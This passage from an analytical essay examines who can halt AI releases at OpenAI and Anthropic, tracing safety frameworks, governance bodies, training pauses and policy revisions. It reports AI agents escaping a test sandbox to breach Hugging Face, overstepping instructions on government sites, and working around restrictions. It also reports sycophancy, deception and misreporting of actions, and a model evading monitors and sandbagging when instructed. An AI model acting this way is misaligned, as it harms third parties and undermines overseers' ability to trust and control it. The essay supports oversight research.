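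There are sensible reasons for this. A committee that can block a release by failing to meet has a power nobody intended to give it, and one accountable person can stop a launch faster than a committee can. FDA directors don't have to follow their reviewers either. But the members of OpenAI's group depend each year on reappointment by the person whose plans they may have to oppose. The FAA has approved new members of Boeing's certification unit since 2022, but Appendix B contains no similar outside check on appointments.

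The framework does make an override easier to detect. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so they can tell if a release went ahead against the group's advice. The public gets OpenAI's reasoning for the decision, but the framework does not commit the company to publishing the group's recommendation.

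Leadership also decides on changes to the framework, after the group advises on them. One clause lets OpenAI require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. S&P faced similar competitive pressure when it discussed loosening its criteria to avoid losing deals, but it had no such conditions to meet.

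In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It did not change the decision rights. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and the new document refers readers to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. However, the new document requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A rating committee that had kept such records would have been much easier to audit.

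### The board's safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has more formal power than the advisory group. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member when the board created the committee in May 2024. He left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee that could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. According to Appendix B, the board may also reverse management's decisions.

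The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety terms before allowing the change. The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

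Management cannot reverse a halt ordered by this committee, but the committee has to know when one is needed. Appendix B gives it "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, but does not require the chief executive to tell it about an override. The shuttle's launch director also had the power to stop the Challenger launch, but he testified that he did not know about Thiokol's objections.

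Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays to releases until OpenAI had put certain safeguards in place. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Under the May 2026 document, the committee also receives material changes to that document "for oversight", which lets it object but does not require its approval.

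### The sycophancy release

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

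*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published a week later, explained what had gone wrong. Among other changes, OpenAI had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, and adding the ratings weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company launched the update despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

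This was a weaker override than the one at Thiokol, since the testers had doubts but apparently did not recommend against the launch. It still put the burden of proof on the testers, who had no measurements to support their doubts. The advisory group would not have been an obvious place to raise the matter either, because its framework was concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, and flattery falls well outside that.

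To correct the mistake, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night, two days after completing the launch, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It also changed its launch rule so that problems with behaviour, including deception and unreliability, could block a release, and it committed to acting on testers' impressions even when the user metrics looked good. The new rule gave reviewers a right they had lacked in April, but it would not be clear whether they could use it until a later dispute.

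### Dissolved teams and departures

OpenAI has repeatedly broken up teams with "alignment" or "readiness" in their names. It set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

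The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the work people do. OpenAI dissolved the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. The Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven members, was meant to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI created it in September 2024 and dissolved it in February 2026, describing the change as routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist.

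None of these teams had the power to stop a release, so closing them did not directly remove any stop authority. The most worrying detail is probably that the Superalignment team did not get the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised it, which suggests that OpenAI gave the promise little priority when other teams wanted the same resources. The closures also left fewer senior people who could raise concerns without being responsible for a product.

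In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety work under a vice-president of research, which put a research executive in the reporting line of the people who judge research models. The company was also reported to have disbanded its Preparedness team, which runs the tests the advisory group relies on, but OpenAI denied the report.

Published documents can't settle that dispute. The *Frontier Governance Framework* still listed a Head of Preparedness in May 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, contains a Preparedness assessment covering all three areas. Someone at OpenAI is therefore still doing this work, but the same staff could produce the same assessment without a separate team or a leader who can take an objection to the chief executive.

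David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken" in an essay about the decision. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism is worth taking seriously because someone in his former job can compare what staff found with what the company publishes. But it is one person's judgement of a large company, and "broken" could mean anything from poor management to reviewers being afraid to object.

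OpenAI also dismissed employees in October over an alleged leak, separately from the reorganisations and Robinson's resignation. Because the allegation concerns confidentiality, the dismissals do not in themselves show that anyone lost a job for opposing a release.

### The first training pause

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI stopped training twice, slowed the development of one model and withheld another.

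| Halt | Reported trigger | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training pause, after the July breach | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run for longer | Work resumed in stages under new controls; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Astra slowdown, announced 7 August | Early evidence that the model had Critical cyber capability | Parts of Astra's development and its release | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
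| Second training pause, announced 25 September | A research model gained limited internet access; agents had also exceeded their instructions on government websites | Training and internal use of the most advanced models | Both had resumed by 23 October, without internet access for frontier training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld 28 September | The model failed tests of staying within its authority and reporting honestly | The planned October release | OpenAI moved on to later models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

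The first halt followed an accident while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. While trying to obtain the test's answers, the agents exploited an unknown bug to get out of the test environment and then gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*.

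OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for good results) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the pause on 18 August. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

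The post describes these as decisions that "we" made and names no person or committee. OpenAI presented the halt as something it had always said it would do, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and head of research Mia Glaese explained the new controls to reporters. Research leaders were evidently involved, but nothing published shows whether the advisory group recommended the halt or anyone opposed it.

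OpenAI said that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays" but did not give a figure. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had just insisted that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to keep training. But continuing was also unattractive, as it had been for Pfizer. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, and carrying on as before could have damaged its reputation and led to legal trouble.

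### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

A more lasting result of the breach was a rule that lets staff stop training without first persuading an executive. OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on internal use of frontier models and their main training runs, and it missed some other work in which models used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship.

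Automated detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

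Under this rule, if the teams receive a page at 2.00 in the morning and still disagree about it at 2.30, the run stops. Thiokol's engineers were in the opposite position in 1986, when they had to prove that the booster would fail. The rule also settles in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear, which is when commercial pressure is most likely to influence a decision. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as an immediate requirement, but OpenAI's own wording is that the teams "are expected to" pause.

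OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That is a large recurring expense, which makes it tempting to cut. The research team helps decide whether an alert is false, although its own work may be at stake. Frequent false alarms could also lead tired staff to clear alerts without investigating them properly. A record of how many alerts the teams received, how quickly they cleared them and how many runs they paused would show whether this was happening.

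The rule also depends on the detectors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol in its other tests.

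In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the 30-minute rule gives staff more formal authority, but a model that is harder to monitor lowers $E$, their chance of finding out what they need to know, so they may never receive the alert that would lead them to pause a run.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development and voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. The company's own testing led to the halt, and the model had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

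OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In expert tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. The post also announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days before the post and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after it.

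The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused many pieces of work on Astra but allowed some training and evaluations to continue if they met its strictest security requirements, which it was still putting in place. This could be seen as a departure from the rule, but OpenAI could answer that Astra did not have a confirmed Critical rating until September, and that it had started adding protections as soon as it suspected one. Both descriptions fit the dates, because the rule does not cover the period when a rating is still in doubt.

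The standard for those protections was also unfinished. The 2025 framework described safeguards for High capability in some detail but none for Critical, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, after OpenAI had begun to suspect that Astra had reached Critical, it was still promising the update, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, the company judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. Reviewers are in a weak position to decide whether a model meets a standard if the company is still writing that standard while it prepares the launch.

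The safeguards themselves seem to have improved a good deal. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also built a test resembling the conditions of the Hugging Face breach, with tempting targets placed around very difficult tasks. Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

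Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who had investigated the breach, did not find such a steep fall encouraging, according to Transformer. A rate of zero could mean that Astra had become much safer, or that it had learned to behave well in situations resembling the test. Only a different kind of test could distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities at launch, so its decision was more cautious than unconditional approval.

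### The second pause and the withheld model

The controls OpenAI introduced in August did not prevent another incident. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives this as the reason for the second training pause. One of the August measures was meant to stop a single compromised system from giving a model unauthorised internet access. Either that protection did not yet cover the research model, or it did not work as intended.

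Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that on Friday 25 September OpenAI disclosed it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, they had found developer keys and used them to collect Department of Education data, which turned out to be public. In another, they had reposted public information from the SEC elsewhere on the internet. A few hours after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its latest models.

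Both accounts could be accurate, but their implications differ. If staff stopped the training because a model had just reached the internet, the new controls were working roughly as OpenAI had described. If the company stopped it because bad news about the summer was coming out, the pressure came from outside and reviewers may have had little to do with the decision. Knowing when the first alert came and when somebody ordered the pause would help to establish why the training stopped.

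OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported on 23 October that OpenAI had restarted reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models, after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training. The second pause therefore lasted about four weeks, twice as long as the first, and ended with an internet ban that is easy to check.

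On Monday 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. This is the decision with the clearest link to internal reviewers. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what work it had done.

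NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns voiced by the company's researchers. Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. Under Appendix B, Altman or a delegate had final authority, but a safety executive gave safety reasons for the refusal, and the product was not released. This case is the strongest public evidence that reviewers at OpenAI can stop a release.

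It also suggests that the launch rule from 2025 had some effect. Like the sycophantic update, GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on some measures, but this time bad behaviour was enough to block it. The 2026 decision was easier in one respect, because the model had failed tests. OpenAI has not yet publicly faced another case like the one in 2025, which was harder because the measurements looked good but a few experienced people felt uneasy.

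It is difficult to say how much OpenAI lost through the refusal. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, when a company would normally want something new to show. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so customers already had a very capable model. Its executives were due at the White House the next day, and Altman had just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. Shipping a more deceptive model that week would have been embarrassing, so the decision is weaker evidence of what would happen in a quieter month or with an older product on sale.

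OpenAI dropped the October launch and said it would work on making its next models safer. It published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 and less than four weeks after announcing that training had resumed. The card includes a section on "blocker deception", so OpenAI was evidently still examining at least one form of dishonesty. To tell whether the new model had improved or the standard had changed, outsiders would need the pass marks for the tests that GPT-6.1 failed and both models' results on them. Jain's public statement included neither.

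### Earlier influence or less independence?

OpenAI's decision to put safety under a research executive may help safety staff hear about a dangerous training plan while it is still easy to change, because they work alongside researchers. It may also make it harder for them to object, because their pay and promotion now depend on someone who wants the research to succeed.

Several of the changes in 2026 support the favourable reading. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment at stages from the selection of training data to the grading of its behaviour during reinforcement learning, which a reviewer who sees a model only in the final week cannot do. The company also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it internally. Being close to the work can also help reviewers notice problems, as it did at Boeing, where members of the company's certification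 unit noticed problems with MCAS that FAA staff did not.

Boeing also shows the risk, because those members' questions never left the company. OpenAI's safety staff could be in the same position if they can reach the chief executive only through the head of research. The chief executive also appoints the advisory group, so a concern might reach the board's committee only if someone in management chose to pass it on.

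The halts don't settle the matter, even though most of them came after the reorganisation or close to it. Two followed incidents outside the company, and the other two followed OpenAI's own tests. All four happened during intense public criticism, which would have made it easier for safety staff to get their way under almost any structure. There is also little to compare them with. The sycophancy release came before the reorganisation, but it is a single case and involved a much less dangerous problem.

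Dated records of objections would be more useful evidence. Suppose that in the year before the reorganisation, safety staff raised 5 objections during training and 20 at the final review. If those numbers were reversed the following year, and researchers changed their plans in response to the early objections, integration would be working. If staff instead raised 5 at each stage, the models might have become safer or the staff might have stopped objecting. An outside team could then retest a sample of the approved models. If it found serious problems that nobody had recorded, it would be more likely that staff had stopped objecting.

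Cases in which safety staff and the research vice-president disagreed would be even more informative. If they never disagree over a year of frequent releases, the company probably isn't recording its disagreements. When they did disagree, the records should show whether the objection reached the advisory group in the reviewer's own words, what the group recommended, and whether the board's committee heard about it before the release. What happened to the reviewer at the next pay round would also matter. OpenAI already promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so the board's committee could ask for much of this now.

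## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others: who can say no on paper

OpenAI's chief executive can approve a model alone, but Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the rule specifying when the two of them had to stop.

Anthropic had published that rule, so outsiders could see it disappear. It has never published a rule for what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree. Comparing versions of a framework will reveal a power that a developer has cut back, but not one it never wrote down.

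### The chief executive and the officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (2025), gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the "ultimate determination" on whether a model was safe enough to release. They kept this authority in version 3.0 (2026) and in version 3.4, which Anthropic adopted in July 2026. The officer also reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for safety work, receives reports of suspected violations and interprets the policy.

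The officer's review is binding if the officer and the chief executive both have to agree, but only advisory if the chief executive prevails in a dispute. The policy does not settle which applies. Under a footnote in version 2.2, the company was to resolve ambiguous wording by following the judgement of the officer "or" the chief executive, which doesn't help if they disagree.

Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in October 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. A founder can contradict a chief executive more safely than an ordinary employee can. But Kaplan also owned part of the company and helped lead the research the officer has to judge.

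Two other bodies take part: the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external group whose trustees elect most of the board.

| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Chief executive and officer | The same | The same |
| When do the board and the Trust hear? | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after the two approve a Risk Report | The same, plus regular briefings for the Trust |
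| When must the board and the Trust approve? | Never | When the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks rivals pose | The same |
| What if safeguards fall short? | Anthropic restricts the model and pauses training of comparable ones | Anthropic must delay only in certain competitive situations | The same, but Anthropic notes that it may also pause by choice |
| Is outside review compulsory? | No | For some reports on highly capable models | Also whenever the Trust asks |

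The board lost some warning time in February 2026. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer had to share a decision to release a model with the board before going ahead, along with the test report and any feedback on it, so a director who disagreed could at least try to stop the launch. Since version 3.0, they have had to tell the board after approving a Risk Report, which covers the dangers of the company's models and appears every three to six months.

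A release between two reports still needs the officer's approval, but the policy sets no deadline for telling the board. If the new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its risks, which the directors can read. In April 2026, the Trust gained a right to regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards. The board receives quarterly updates on suspected violations of the policy.

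### The end of the pause commitment

Version 2.2 described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards and they were not ready, the chief executive and the officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of protection. If those were impossible, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or delete its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If a model still in training turned out to be at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic would pause the training until its security was good enough.

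Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it, so the burden of proof was on the people who wanted to go ahead. In Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, a rule like this protects even an overworked reviewer.

The commitment had an exception, stated only in a footnote near the end of the main text. If a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the American government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how the exception grew. In 2023, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.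 Anthropic broadened it in the second version of the policy.

Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. But it now recommends, rather than requires, a strong argument that more dangerous models will not cause a catastrophe, and it wrote that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations unilaterally.

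Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to commit to strict future safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now makes weaker commitments and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The officer probably lost some real authority, although their formal authority did not change. Before, an officer who wanted to refuse could point to a written rule, and management would have had to invoke the exception and defend it in public. Now the officer has to persuade the chief executive that this particular model is too dangerous, often with uncertain evidence, which is closer to the position of Thiokol's engineers.

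Public goals partly fill the gap. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets and assesses its own progress towards them. These targets can lead to useful work, but missing one does not stop a release. For example, Anthropic wanted its internal methods for bypassing its biological and chemical weapons filters to match or exceed the combined efforts of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reported success in October, almost three months ahead of schedule.

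### Delays that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay its work in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by a threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their safeguards before it continues.

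These conditions are hard to meet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will therefore seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. A single careless competitor also cancels the duty to match the careful ones. Anthropic would have to wait if it were far ahead or if all its rivals were cautious. It would not have to wait in a close race that includes one reckless developer, which is where a reviewer would face the most commercial pressure.

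Another clause covers safeguards that a competitor has already shown to be better. If Anthropic could introduce them at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match them, but it doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime.

Version 3.0 also gave the board and the Trust a new power, binding review of some Risk Reports. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but argue that releasing its model adds little to the danger because its rivals' models are just as dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

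The approval requirement covers the argument most likely to loosen standards in a race, but the policy does not name anyone to decide whether that argument played a "major" role. The chief executive and the officer approve the report, so they may also judge whether they need anyone else's approval.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had expected that a model would clearly cross a threshold, and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

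Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

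Anthropic's broadest argument was that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument may well be right, but any developer in a race can make it, however dangerous its own model is. It would be more convincing if Anthropic had committed in advance to what evidence would prove it wrong.

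Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to the rewrite but viewed it more favourably as they studied it. They thought removing the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred an open change to a promise the company would not keep, or to an exception that would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally.

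They also noted that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason to decide that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. Strict consequences can therefore make the judgement that triggers them less reliable. An auditor should examine who decides that a threshold has not been reached as closely as what would happen if it had.

Critics complained that Anthropic had made the commitment seem more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it. Version 2.2 supports the critics, since it put the commitment in its first sentence and the exception in its seventeenth footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said its biggest change was the move away from "implied" commitments to pause. Anyone who had taken a job at the company or supported it because of the promise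 could reasonably feel misled by the word "implied".

Anthropic could have softened the change without promising to pause. Williams and Freund suggested requiring board approval before the company released any model above a certain capability level, or guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for the safety goals, neither of which would have depended on what competitors did.

### The smaller edits

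Anthropic (2026) publishes old versions of its policy and explains each change, so outsiders can follow the policy over time. Several earlier edits also loosened requirements, usually for a plausible reason.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed tests. Under the same revision, a model that reached the threshold for surviving and copying itself without human help would trigger more tests and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

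In May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with continuing access to a model's weights. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without filters, and that theft by a few employees would do little to change this. The argument is sensible, but when a company narrows a standard just as it has to meet it, people may suspect that it could not have met the original one.

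One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but admitted that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Version 3.0, awkwardly timed two weeks later, removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

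Anthropic would not have had to pause if it had kept the requirement, because it already had the security that the lower threshold required. It had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered much of what it would have had to explain if the model had crossed the threshold. Still, Anthropic removed the requirement shortly after admitting that it could barely show that the requirement did not apply. Auditors should judge such edits together, not one at a time, as with the damage to the shuttle's O-rings.

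Later edits strengthened one internal check and weakened another. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the Trust approve the choice of outside reviewers and request reviews itself. In July, version 3.4 required the full Risk Report to go to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information as the company grew, but fewer employees can now check whether the public report leaves out something important.

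### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic soon had to apply the new rules. The threshold for automated AI research is mainly about whether AI is helping to double the pace of progress. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind the best model by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81, because it would contain two normal years of growth. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

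On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share offering documents that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

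Counting expected progress makes the threshold more useful as a warning, because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time it shows up in test results. In an earlier filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only after it happened.

A few days earlier, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had access to a private version of the August 2026 Risk Report, had questioned Anthropic's judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that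 the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

METR's disagreement may have influenced Anthropic's announcement five days later, but the timing does not prove it. The review shows that an outsider with enough access can publicly question a threshold decision. But Anthropic still controlled much of what the public could learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

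Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for acceleration, which required, at a minimum, security that could stop a state from stealing the model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead has to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse detailed records of its AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and publish its findings for outside review. This work is demanding, and some of it could reveal a reason to stop. But Anthropic can continue training in the meantime, unless one of the clauses about competitors applies.

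### Stops that no rule required

Anthropic has held back several times in 2026 when no rule required it to. In April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to a limited group of organisations instead of releasing it to the public. Version 3.0 of its written policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and version 2.2 had listed them only as a capability to keep assessing. The decision shows that the company could restrict a valuable product for safety reasons, but also that its policy did not cover one of the most pressing dangers.

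In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension, like OpenAI's first training pause, followed an accident.

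The most expensive stop came in November, when Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz reports that, according to Amodei, no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Anthropic had moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time.

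Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on making future ones more capable. This wait is much shorter than the legal minimum of 60 to 90 days that its chief executive, Amodei, proposed for the industry.

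The pretraining delay is better evidence of restraint than the October suspension, because Anthropic gave up time in a close race when no accident had prompted it to. It had also sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so investors were watching. But Amodei announced the delay in an essay, and the published accounts do not mention a reviewer who asked for it. The delay may show the chief executive's good judgement, but it does not show that the officer could have stopped the work against his wishes.

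In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Version 3.1 of the policy had already made clear that the company may pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Because such pauses are voluntary, Anthropic can end them without breaking a rule or asking the board. The old commitment would have given the officer grounds to insist that work stay paused until the safeguards were adequate.

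### The Trust and the founders' share

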